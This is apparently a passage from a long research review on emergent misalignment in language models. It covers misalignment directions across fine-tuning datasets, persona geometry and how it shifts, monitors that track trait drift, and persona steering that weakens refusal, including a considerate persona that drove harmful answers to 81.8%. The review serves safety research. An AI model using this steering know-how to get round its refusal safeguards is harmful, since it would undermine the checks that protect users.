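The data view also conflicts with the idea that different harmful datasets push a model in the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) give the main defence of that idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They report that models fine-tuned on different data converge on one linear representation of general misalignment. A representation of purely narrow harm also exists, but to make a model learn it they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much a model's output probabilities have changed. The general representation fits the training data better, is more robust to disturbance and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pre-training text. A model would therefore tend to become broadly harmful because that is easier to learn.

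In work from 2025, as Li and colleagues describe it, the same group subtracted the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. The resulting directions for different training sets mostly had cosines above 0.8 with each other. Li and colleagues accept this result for datasets written as advice, but they found that those datasets are also close together in activation space. They therefore computed directions for models trained on data outside this cluster, including advice rewritten as code. They also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant likes things like out-of-tune recorder solos.

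| Model | Training sets whose directions they compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
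| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The comparison between medical advice and the same advice written as code is the most telling, because only the form differs. In the code version, a function might take a blood donor's details and return the same wrong verdict on eligibility. Changing a dataset's format also reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that some reported misalignment may be an artefact of datasets and tests.

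However, two models may still have something in common when the cosine between their directions is low. Each direction contains every difference between a model's misaligned and aligned answers, which may include differences in format. If two directions share a harmful component of length 1 and each also has its own format component of length 2, with all three components at right angles, their cosine is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. This is close to the 0.18 for financial advice and insecure code. The values of −0.04 and −0.12 are harder to explain this way.

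Li and colleagues also deleted directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Deleting its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but deleting the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If the two models shared a harmful component, deleting either direction should have made the answers safer.

The increase is surprising on any view. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so deleting one should have left the other almost unchanged. The deletion may have damaged something that was holding the harm back. The increase might also be a side effect of disturbing the model at that layer. Li and colleagues didn't test this by deleting a random direction in any of their three conditions. Comparing against random directions can change the conclusion. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and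 Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026), directions transferred between different model families reduced unwanted behaviour, but random directions did so about equally well.

The evidence supports a shared misalignment direction among datasets of similar form, but counts against one common to all datasets. A direction extracted from a model trained on bad advice may therefore not work for detecting or safely removing the harm caused by training on code.

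### Problems with the distance result

The correlation of −0.73 describes groups of prompts, and it would be weaker for single prompts because averaging removes much of the noise. Suppose distance explains a share s of the variation in harm between single prompts, the relationship is linear and the rest is independent noise. With 20 prompts per group, distance then explains this share of the variation between groups:

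s / [s + (1 − s)/20]

If s is only 0.05, the result is 0.51, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.72, the same as the ordinary (Pearson) correlation that Li and colleagues report for the groups. Distance could therefore predict well which kinds of prompt will become dangerous while explaining only about 5% of the differences between individual prompts.

Ordinary learning may also explain some of the correlation. A model trained on risky financial advice will give risky answers about money, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that one of the eight standard test questions asks how to make a quick buck. That study counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it falls outside the subject of the training data. The prompts closest to a medical dataset probably include health questions, so it would be useful to measure the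 correlation without them.

A more serious problem is that prompts differ in how much room they leave for harm. A request to translate a sentence leaves little, and a request for life advice leaves a lot. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate this open-endedness and found that, for the three advice datasets, the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. Eight of the 12 combinations used one of those datasets. The relationship was not strong for insecure code, so the results for the four insecure-code models are more convincing.

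Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that prompts that left more room for a coherent harmful answer tended to produce more harm after fine-tuning. Harm also spread more readily between prompts with the same task, such as tutoring or summarising, than between prompts on the same topic. Open-endedness remains a possible explanation despite the near-zero correlation in the original models, because the room a prompt leaves for harm makes little difference until a model tends to give harmful answers.

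Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which exaggerates the size of the effect. This choice probably does not create the effect, since they found negative correlations across many layers. The distance measure can matter more. For Gemma trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance reversed the sign, so that prompts farther from the training data got more harmful answers. That model's activations differ greatly in length and little in direction, so Euclidean distance mostly measured differences in length.

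The scoring is also rough. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human scores on 200 answers, and the average agreement with two other language models was about the same. Random mistakes would weaken a correlation with distance, so they can't have produced this one. A consistent bias could have produced it, for instance if the judge scored bad advice more harshly than a bad story. A single score can also hide important differences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found very different kinds of bad behaviour in models with similar overall rates of misalignment.

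The most worrying failure for safety occurs when questions are reworded. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which barely changed their meaning but moved the harm score by 52 to 74 points on average. Distance from the training data could not predict these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. It did little better with paraphrases, where correlations were between −0.23 and +0.07. A developer who got a harmless answer to one wording of a distant prompt could not assume that the next wording would be safe.

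They partly solved this by fitting a direction, w, to the harm scores and predicting harm from

(x − c) · w

Its correlations with harm ranged from 0.33 to 0.75 across the models and kinds of rewording. But fitting w requires harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer can't compute the measure before training. The measure can also give very different predictions for two prompts equally far from the training data, so it is no longer a distance.

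Tracing harm to individual training examples has had mixed success too. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the parameter changes that training on a model's broadly harmful answers would produce with those from 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. If harm follows the data, the insecure examples should match better. A randomly chosen insecure example matched better than a randomly chosen secure one about 87% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

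Li and colleagues trained all their models on fixed example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Results from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, suggest that the pattern may not extend to other methods. Askin and colleagues used misaligned teachers to train students on harmless prompts, and the students became misaligned. The prompts affected how much misalignment the students inherited, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks were most affected. Closeness to the training prompts would therefore have been a poor guide to where the harm appeared.

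### The reply from persona theorists

The best reply is that distance from the training data may predict where harm appears without explaining why there is any. Li and colleagues compute the centre of the training data from the prompts alone, so replacing insecure answers with secure ones for the same coding requests would not move it. But Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in controls trained on secure code or on insecure code requested for teaching, which is what the persona selection model would predict.

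*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers the most direct evidence for this reply. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed each response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the words of the response were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Responses from four unrelated domains, including code, gave largely overlapping sets of directions in activation space.

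Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This result is hard to explain by similarity to the training data, since the directions existed before the model had seen the harmful data.

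A large caveat to this result is that, with the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have stopped it from representing any bad adviser. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36%. Fine-tuning on insecure code and on the same code with an educational purpose also did not produce the expected difference in judged answers. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher on one model.

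Another result from Askin and colleagues is easier to explain with personas. They used narrow training to make models misaligned, then trained them on good answers for a different subject or task. Most of these datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. If harm depended only on closeness to the harmful examples, good examples about something else should have left much of it in place. A shared character, or some other general change in the model, would explain why most of these datasets worked.

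The two accounts can be combined. Training on harmful answers could strengthen a bad persona, which could be most likely to appear on prompts like those in the training data. A persona theorist would expect something like this, because a prompt similar to the training prompts is evidence that the same character is answering.

Even so, evidence that personas play a part in harm after fine-tuning does not show that their distance from the assistant matters. The persona directions that Nadaf found had a cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction, and when Nadaf removed only the part at right angles to the assistant direction during fine-tuning, broad misalignment still fell to 0.0%. In that model at least, broad misalignment depended on a part of the persona structure other than the one that separates the assistant from other roles. Li and colleagues' correlations do not settle whether static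 distance is of any use as a measure of risk, because each one compares prompts within a single model. A model whose demon persona is far from its assistant persona might still become less harmful than others after training on the same data, but testing that would require comparing many models.

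## How persona geometry changes when fine-tuning misaligns a model

A developer might have vectors for a model's assistant, tutor and demon personas from before and after training on insecure code made the model broadly misaligned. The assistant may have moved towards the demon while the other two stayed in place, all three may have moved together, or the whole arrangement may have changed so that the earlier geometry no longer describes the model. Anyone who measures distance from the assistant needs to know which of these happened, because the method uses the other personas as fixed reference points.

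The persona selection model suggests that harmful training moves the assistant towards dangerous personas, because it makes a darker version of the assistant more probable. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o also supports this view. If harm instead depends mainly on distance to the training data, there is no particular reason to expect the assistant to move towards a villain. Two groups of researchers measured the change directly in 2026, and their results conflict on whether the personas spread out or bunch together.

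### The shift that all roles share

In a small, preliminary project, one group studied Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that narrow fine-tuning had misaligned. They computed vectors for the same roles in each misaligned model and its original, using between 48 and 200 roles depending on the model family. They considered two ways fine-tuning might cause misalignment. In persona corruption, every role behaves worse than before. In role miscasting, the roles stay the same, but ordinary questions now bring out a bad one. They expected corruption to appear as a shift of all the roles and miscasting as a shift of the assistant in particular.

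The average of all the roles' shifts in a model accounted for most of the total movement, and no role moved against it. If the roles had moved in independent random directions, the average would have accounted for about 1%.

The shared shift alone is poor evidence that fine-tuning has corrupted a model, because the roles also moved together in a fine-tuned model that had stayed aligned and coherent. Narrow fine-tuning seems to cause this shift whether or not it does any harm.

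The way a model's traits shift during fine-tuning may still help detect misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked seven traits in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they trained. One low-dimensional axis explained 65.5% of the variation in how the traits drifted. A monitor based on the pattern of drift missed 2.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.9% of safe ones. It may need recalibrating for very different kinds of training.

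### The assistant's extra movement

Since every role moves, the more useful question is whether the assistant moves farther than the rest. The group answered it in four steps:

1. Subtract each role's original vector from its new one.
2. Project the difference onto the original model's Assistant Axis, which gives the role's movement towards the assistant end (positive) or away from it (negative).
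3. Take the median movement over all the roles, including the assistant.
4. Subtract the median from the assistant's own movement.

With m(r) for the movement of role r, the assistant's extra movement is

e = m(a) − median of m(r), where m(r) = [(r′ − r) · v] / ‖v‖

A negative value means the assistant has moved farther from its own end of the axis than the typical role has. Here is an invented example with five personas.

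| Persona | Position before | Position after | Movement | Extra movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 10 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| Teacher | 7 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Poet | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Pirate | 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Demon | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The median movement is −2, so the assistant's extra movement is −5 − (−2) = −3. Its gap from the demon along the axis has shrunk from 9 to 5. If all five personas had moved by −5, the extra movement would be 0 and the gap would still be 9. The extra movement therefore measures how far fine-tuning moves the assistant along the axis relative to a typical role.

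In every family tested, the models whose assistant persona had moved farthest relative to the other roles also gave misaligned answers most often. The choice of roles made little difference. When the researchers recomputed the measure on 1,000 random halves of the role list, the relationship within each family kept its sign 99.9% of the time. They also got nearly the same values whether they told the model to be an assistant or gave it no role (r = 0.96).

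*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that misaligning training weakened features for assistant identity, refusal and crisis response in four models, and strengthened features for role-play in which the model steps out of its assistant role. Only 7% to 27% of features changed their activity. This looks more like a move away from the assistant persona than a change to the model's whole repertoire.

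### How far to trust the link with misalignment

Each family had only three to five fine-tuned models. With three models, ranking them by extra movement would match their order of misalignment by chance one time in six. With five, the chance is one in 120. The result was statistically significant only for Qwen, the one family with enough models. The agreement between families is weak evidence because each family contributes so few points.

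The researchers also correlated many other geometric measures, taken at five depths in each model, with misalignment. The measures based on the assistant had the strongest correlations. But none of the correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number tested, so this one could be partly due to chance.

In their steering experiments, steering against the assistant's extra movement worked less well than steering against the shift that all roles share, even though the extra movement tracked misalignment best. If the extra movement caused the harm, steering against it should have worked better. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen models but failed in Llama, where that shift did not line up with the difference between aligned and misaligned answers.

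Models with more misaligned default behaviour also did not behave significantly worse in their other roles, though one would expect them to if training had corrupted every role equally. The group is rightly cautious about this result, because asking a model to play a role adds an instruction to the prompt, and fine-tuned models may react to that instruction differently.

An assistant that moves along the axis becomes more like a typical role, which could be a harmless one such as a poet, so even a solid correlation would not show that it had moved towards the demon. In the Qwen models, the common shift did tilt towards an evil role, but the data do not establish this for the other families. The only Gemma model also differed in its training method, because its developers updated all its parameters rather than a small added set.

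Nadaf offers firmer evidence that misaligned models move in a particular direction, although only in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He compared three versions fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After he removed a component common to all three, their shifts still had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the model. But all three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found much less agreement between models trained on advice and models trained on code.

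### Coarser and less stable characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. In this "persona-model collapse", the model loses some of the distinctions between its personas and plays each one less consistently. This can happen alongside a shift towards a darker assistant.

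The experiment compared three versions each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models: the original, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times per statement, for about 30,000 ratings per version.

The models trained on insecure code chose extreme ratings far more often. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. On a personality questionnaire, its share of extreme answers rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after training on insecure code and fell slightly, to 27.1%, after training on secure code.

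Repeated answers also became less stable. Costa and Vicente measure stability as one divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings. It fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, meaning the ratings were roughly four times as scattered. But it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind causes much of the damage. The size of the variation differed more clearly, since most unstable answers varied by a single point after secure code but more often by two or more after insecure code. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and statement after insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none in the original model.

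A general loss of ability does not seem to explain this. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test after the harmful training. GPT-4o also looked up numbers in a table correctly 300 times out of 300 in the same answer format, so it could still follow the instructions. Other harmful data had smaller effects. Bad medical, financial and sports advice reduced stability by 38% to 47% in two Qwen models, while good medical advice reduced it by 26%.

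"Collapse" is an awkward name for one of the results, because the characters' average ratings moved farther apart after fine-tuning on insecure code. The spread between them grew by 70% on average. In the abstract of their conference version, Costa and Vicente treat this spread as a measure of the ability to differentiate characters, which would mean the misaligned models had improved. In the full paper, they explain the increase by saying the characters have become cruder. If a tour guide who used to answer 3 now answers 5, and a colleague who used to answer 2 now answers 0, they are farther apart but less nuanced. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a large distance between two personas is not necessarily a sign of health.

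Costa and Vicente also tested whether the misaligned models had turned into villains. They had three original models play eight toxic characters, including a xenophobic radio host and a cult leader's lieutenant. These characters gave low scores to care and fairness. The misaligned models, answering as themselves, still gave care and fairness high scores, and they scored loyalty, authority or purity higher than before. None of the eight characters showed that pattern. But a manipulative villain might well claim to care about fairness, and a model that had started to agree strongly with everything would produce much the same scores.

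### The participation ratio

Costa and Vicente looked for collapse inside a model by recording activations for 1,000 character descriptions at all 94 layers of each of the three versions of Qwen3-235B. They then calculated how many dimensions these activations effectively spanned.

The measure they chose, the participation ratio, starts from principal component analysis. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variance of the persona vectors along each component. Then

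PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes PR as the number of equally active dimensions that would match the measured spread. PR is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and it equals the total number of dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction.

| Variances | Calculation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12² / 48 | 3.00 |
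| 10, 1, 1 | 12² / 102 | 1.41 |
| 20, 1, 1 | 22² / 402 | 1.20 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 8² / 38 | 1.68 |

Moving all the personas by the same vector does not change the variances, so it does not change the ratio. Doubling every distance does not change the ratio either. A lower ratio after harmful training therefore can't come from a uniform shift of the personas towards evil, and Costa and Vicente chose the measure for this reason.

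The last two rows of the table show that the ratio can change without the model losing or gaining distinctions between personas. When the variances go from 10, 1 and 1 to 20, 1 and 1, the ratio falls because one large contrast has grown, but the smaller differences between personas are all still there. When they go from 10, 1 and 1 to 6, 1 and 1, the ratio rises, although the personas have only moved closer together.

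In Qwen3-235B, training on insecure code lowered the ratio at the final layer by 10.5%. Training on secure code, the benign control, lowered it by about 3.5%, which leaves about 7 percentage points that the control doesn't account for. Over all 94 layers, the average difference between the two fine-tuned versions was only 0.52 points. Most of the effect is in the last few layers, close to where the model chooses its next word.

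Costa and Vicente did only one training run for each condition. They recalculated the ratio on random subsets of the characters, which shows how much the choice of characters matters but not whether a second training run would give the same result. The fine-tuned models were also much less coherent. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-235B's coherence score fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code. Incoherence alone can't easily explain why the insecure-code model lost more dimensions, because the secure-code model was slightly less coherent. Still, comparing two models this incoherent gives only weak evidence about coherent ones.

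### Why one group found more dimensions and the other fewer

The group that worked with role vectors found the opposite. In their models, the participation ratio and two other estimates of dimensionality rose after every fine-tune, including the controls. One of those two, effective rank, is more sensitive to the many directions with little variance, according to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The choice of formula is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict, and differences in what the researchers recorded are a more promising explanation.

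| | Role-vector project | Costa and Vicente |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions after harmful training | Rose in every model | Fell, mainly in the final layers |
| Dimensions after benign training | Rose | Fell less at the final layer |
| Personas | 48 to 200 roles | 1,000 short descriptions |
| Tokens | Average over the model's answers | Last token of the prompt |
| Layers | All recorded, main results at 70% of the depth | All 94 |
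| Models | Several, including 8B, 12B and 14B models | Qwen3-235B |

The choice of tokens seems the most likely cause. An activation at the end of a fixed prompt is the same every time, whereas an average over answers depends on what the model writes. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers more erratic, as Costa and Vicente found even for benign data, the role vectors become noisier. This noise spreads over many directions and raises the participation ratio. In the earlier example with variances of 10, 1 and 1, adding 0.05 in each of 100 directions, including the original three, raises the ratio from 1.41 to 2.79, although the model has learned no new distinctions.

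This would explain why the ratio rose in the controls as well, but it can't be the whole explanation. After the researchers subtracted the common shift from each role's movement, a single component still accounted for 17% to 54% of what was left, compared with 1% to 3% for random noise. So some of the remaining change is structured, and they suggest any sign of miscasting would appear there.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, recommend measuring prompts and different parts of the answer separately for a related reason. Training a model on long reasoning could leave its reading of a prompt intact but make the later parts of its answers more alike. In persona research, measurements at the end of the prompt show how the model has interpreted a character description, while measurements during the answer show how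 it uses that interpretation.

The layer matters for the same reason. At the last token of the prompt, the final layer's activations are used to predict the first word of the reply. A model trained on thousands of coding tasks might begin almost every reply the same way, which would make these activations vary less even if the model still represented the characters differently. Costa and Vicente saw an extreme case in DeepSeek-V3.1, which they left out of their main analysis because both fine-tuned versions answered most ordinary questions with code. They did not test whether similar openings explain the result in Qwen3-235B.

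The number of roles affects the absolute values. *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out, for the same formula, that N personas can show at most N − 1 dimensions, so 48 roles can show at most 47. But each group compared the same list of roles before and after training, so this limit alone would not turn a fall into a rise. Model size and family could also matter. Running both procedures on the same model would test this, but no one has done so yet.

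The two main findings can both be true. The participation ratio describes the whole set of personas, so with 1,000 characters in the calculation, the assistant's extra movement could be very large and barely change the ratio.

### What a changing map would do to the measure

If fine-tuning shifts the assistant and the roles together, the distance between them stays the same. To detect such a shift, a developer would have to keep the vectors from the original model and measure the new assistant's position against them. The size of the shift alone would not show that the model had become misaligned, because a harmless fine-tune also moved every role.

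Distance is most useful as a measure of risk if fine-tuning moves the assistant but leaves the other roles roughly where they were. The role positions measured before fine-tuning would then still be valid reference points, and a shrinking distance between the assistant and the demon role would be a meaningful sign of risk. The results showing that the assistant moves more than the median role suggest that this is what happens, but they don't compare its movement with that of any harmful role.

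If training changes the map itself, a distance of 5 may not mean the same thing before and after. The same prompt would still have the label "demon", but the model might now play a different demon. The participation ratio could miss this change entirely, because the cloud would have exactly the same shape if the tutor and the demon swapped places.

There is fairly good evidence that the arrangement of personality traits inside a model usually survives fine-tuning that misaligns it. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, compared this arrangement in aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes and found it highly stable. Vectors taken from the original model could still regulate misalignment in the fine-tuned one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial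 advice cut the model's score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Depending on the method, steering with an honesty vector from the original model raised the score to between 74.6% and 79.4% and cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

The study's conclusion that misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction is a little too strong, because a vector from before fine-tuning can still work after a moderate rotation. If the direction had turned by 45 degrees, the old vector would still have a cosine of 0.71 with the new one, and stronger steering could make up the difference. A successful transfer therefore shows that the old vector is still usable for steering, but distances between personas may have changed.

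The role-vector group measured how far the Assistant Axis rotated. It rotated least in the aligned control, but it rotated as much in a control that had become incoherent without becoming misaligned as it did in the misaligned models. Rotation would therefore give a developer reason to think that something had gone wrong with the model, but not that the model had become dangerous.

How much the kind of collapse that Costa and Vicente describe matters could depend on the layer at which a developer measures. Lu and colleagues built their role vectors at a middle layer, and in Qwen3-235B the number of effective dimensions changed only slightly and unevenly outside the final layers. Distances measured in the middle of the model are therefore less affected by such a collapse, but measuring there would also miss it.

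## Whether the measure holds across models and methods

The evidence so far is discouraging for a universal threshold, such as a regulator approving chat models only if their demon persona is at least a set distance from their assistant persona. For such a threshold to work, the same distance would have to mean roughly the same risk in every model, whether a prompt or a steering vector brought out the demon persona. That relationship would also have to hold regardless of how researchers turn activations into a number.

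### Prompted and steered personas

*Persona Non Grata* compares the same personas across models and ways of inducing them. The team built 25 personas from the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten were high or low in one trait, ten combined several, four were callous or manipulative characters, such as a narcissist, and one was neutral.

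The team induced the personas in four chat models using three methods: a short description in the system prompt, that description plus five harmless example exchanges, and steering with a vector for each trait. They then sent the models about 380 harmful requests on eight subjects, and a safety classifier judged the answers. The study covers 5,568 conditions, counting each combination of model, persona, method, subject and repeated run separately. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers.

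| Model | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering | Neutral persona, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

When system prompts set the persona, mostly the same personas were dangerous in every model. The rank correlation was 0.96 between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and between 0.71 and 0.77 for every other pair of models. This agreement helps anyone who wants to reuse a list of risky personas, but it has little to do with distance, because every model read the same descriptions and a developer can find the ranking by testing prompts without recording any activations.

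The steering results are less consistent across models. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 8.7% to 81.8% across personas in Llama, but only from 9.5% to 11.7% in Gemma, so there is little difference by which to rank Gemma's personas. The study's list of statistical tests includes a correlation of 0.70 between the two models' steering rankings, but the rates it reports for individual personas produce a correlation of only about 0.24.

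The relationships between trait vectors vary much less across models than risk does. The team computed the cosine between each pair of trait vectors in every model, and these cosines correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 between models. The correlation between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B was 0.96, yet steering produced harmful answers 61.8% of the time in one and 3.5% in the other.

Part of that gap probably comes from how strong the steering was relative to each model's activations. The team used vectors of length 1 and a steering strength of 1.0 in all four models, although activations are much longer in some models than in others. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used a strength of 2,000 to make an earlier Gemma model less sycophantic, though they steered at one layer instead of eight. Under steering, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers about as often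 as they did with the neutral persona, as one would expect if the steering had almost no effect. *Persona Non Grata* suggests that these models' safety mechanisms withstand steering, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

Comparing two reasoning models is fairer, because both have 32 billion parameters and come from the Qwen family. At the same steering strength, the most dangerous persona produced harmful answers 60.0% of the time in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In QwQ-32B, the average was 9.3% and the persona made little difference. So the risk seems to vary between models, though perhaps less than it appears to in the main table.

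### A considerate persona that becomes dangerous

The persona behind that 60.0% is highly conscientious and highly agreeable. Its system prompt describes someone organised, thorough, sympathetic and kind. When Llama-3.1-8B played this persona from the prompt, it gave harmful answers to 3.7% of the requests, about the same rate as the neutral persona. When the team steered the model towards the same two traits, the rate rose to 81.8%, the highest of any steered persona, compared with 66.2% for a persona that combined narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. In Qwen3.5-27B, the same conscientious and agreeable persona was the safest of the steered ones, at 1.5%.

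In the team's examples, the steered Llama model treated harmful requests as legitimate tasks and carried them out thoroughly but without cruelty, much like the compliant persona in Zhong and Li's experiments. Its answers were coherent, whereas some answers from the callous personas were close to gibberish, though the classifier still marked them as unsafe.

Steering might have expressed the persona more strongly than prompting did, so the team compared prompted and steered answers to 50 everyday questions. A language model scored how strongly each answer showed the intended traits, on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the five steering strengths tested, the one already used matched the prompts best, so the 81.8% figure does not need adjusting.

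The steered personas were only loosely matched to their prompted versions, because the team chose one strength for three personas together. At that strength, the considerate persona was 0.41 points away from its prompted version, compared with 0.33 at the next lower strength. A test at a quarter of the usual strength is more convincing. Steering then produced fewer harmful answers overall than prompting did, yet the ranking of five selected personas was still nearly the reverse of the prompted one (−0.90). Across all 24 personas at the usual strength, the reversal is much weaker (−0.37) and not statistically significant.

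*Persona Non Grata* offers a partial explanation based on the refusal direction. The table shows how closely each trait vector aligns with that direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and how often the model gave harmful answers when steered towards the high or low end of the trait.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal direction | Harmful answers, steered high | Harmful answers, steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
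| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

Conscientiousness points most strongly away from refusal, and neuroticism is the only trait that points towards it. Ranking the traits by the difference between their high and low columns gives almost the same order as ranking them by cosine. The table also contains a control that the team doesn't emphasise. The high and low pushes for a trait have the same length and opposite directions, so length can't explain why one neuroticism push produced seven times as many harmful answers as the other.

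The explanation fails when traits combine. Low conscientiousness and high neuroticism each push Llama towards refusal, and on their own they led to harmful answers 29.5% and 8.7% of the time. By this explanation, a persona with both traits should be among the safest, but it gave harmful answers 73.8% of the time. The team acknowledges that its explanation works only for single traits.

The team added one vector per trait, so the combined vectors were longer, and 13 of the 14 personas with several traits gave harmful answers about 60% of the time or more, whatever their character. Adding a long enough vector in almost any direction may damage refusal in this model. The team could have tested this with random vectors of the same length, but none of its checks used them.

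The main problem for static distance is that prompting and steering produce different activations, so the distance to a persona, such as the considerate one, depends on how the persona is induced. Across three personas in Llama, activations from the two kinds of prompt had average cosines of 0.83 to 0.92 with each other. Activations from prompting and steering had cosines below 0.20 at some of the later layers, though the team seems to have used four times the usual steering strength here, which would exaggerate the difference.

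Defenders of the distance measure can reasonably focus on prompts for closed models, because users of a hosted chatbot can't change its activations. But anyone can steer the activations of a model whose parameters are public.

### Similar effects from nearly perpendicular vectors

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether role vectors made for general use could reduce sycophancy. They compared the vectors that Lu and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with a vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy, using about 2,000 questions that each had a sycophantic and an honest answer. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that agreed with the user on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion.

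Steering towards three critical roles (sceptic, devil's advocate and judge) achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on sycophancy in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Yet all the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with cosines between −0.17 and 0.17. In Gemma, steering towards the three critical roles reduced sycophancy even though their vectors had zero or slightly positive cosines with the purpose-built vector, which points towards sycophancy.

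Gemma's 68% is a firmer result than the Qwen figure. Random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, and their effects varied so much that the three roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. Kelkar and colleagues disclose that they used sycophancy data to tune the steering strength and dropped four of their 11 conditions from the main analysis after seeing the results.

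Two of the dropped conditions, the vectors for the scientist and contrarian roles, reduced sycophancy in both models, but the researchers had to steer towards these roles in Gemma and away from them in Qwen. A developer who found a protective direction in one model and copied the method to another could therefore steer the second model in the wrong direction.

Nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects because behaviour depends on how the later layers process them, which the cosine between the vectors doesn't measure. Suppose adding a vector v changes the model's preference for agreeing by g · v, where g = (−1, −0.68). Let the purpose-built vector, with its sign chosen to reduce sycophancy, be (1, 0) and the sceptic's vector be (0, 1). They are perpendicular, but the first changes the preference by −1 and the second by −0.68, or 68% as much.

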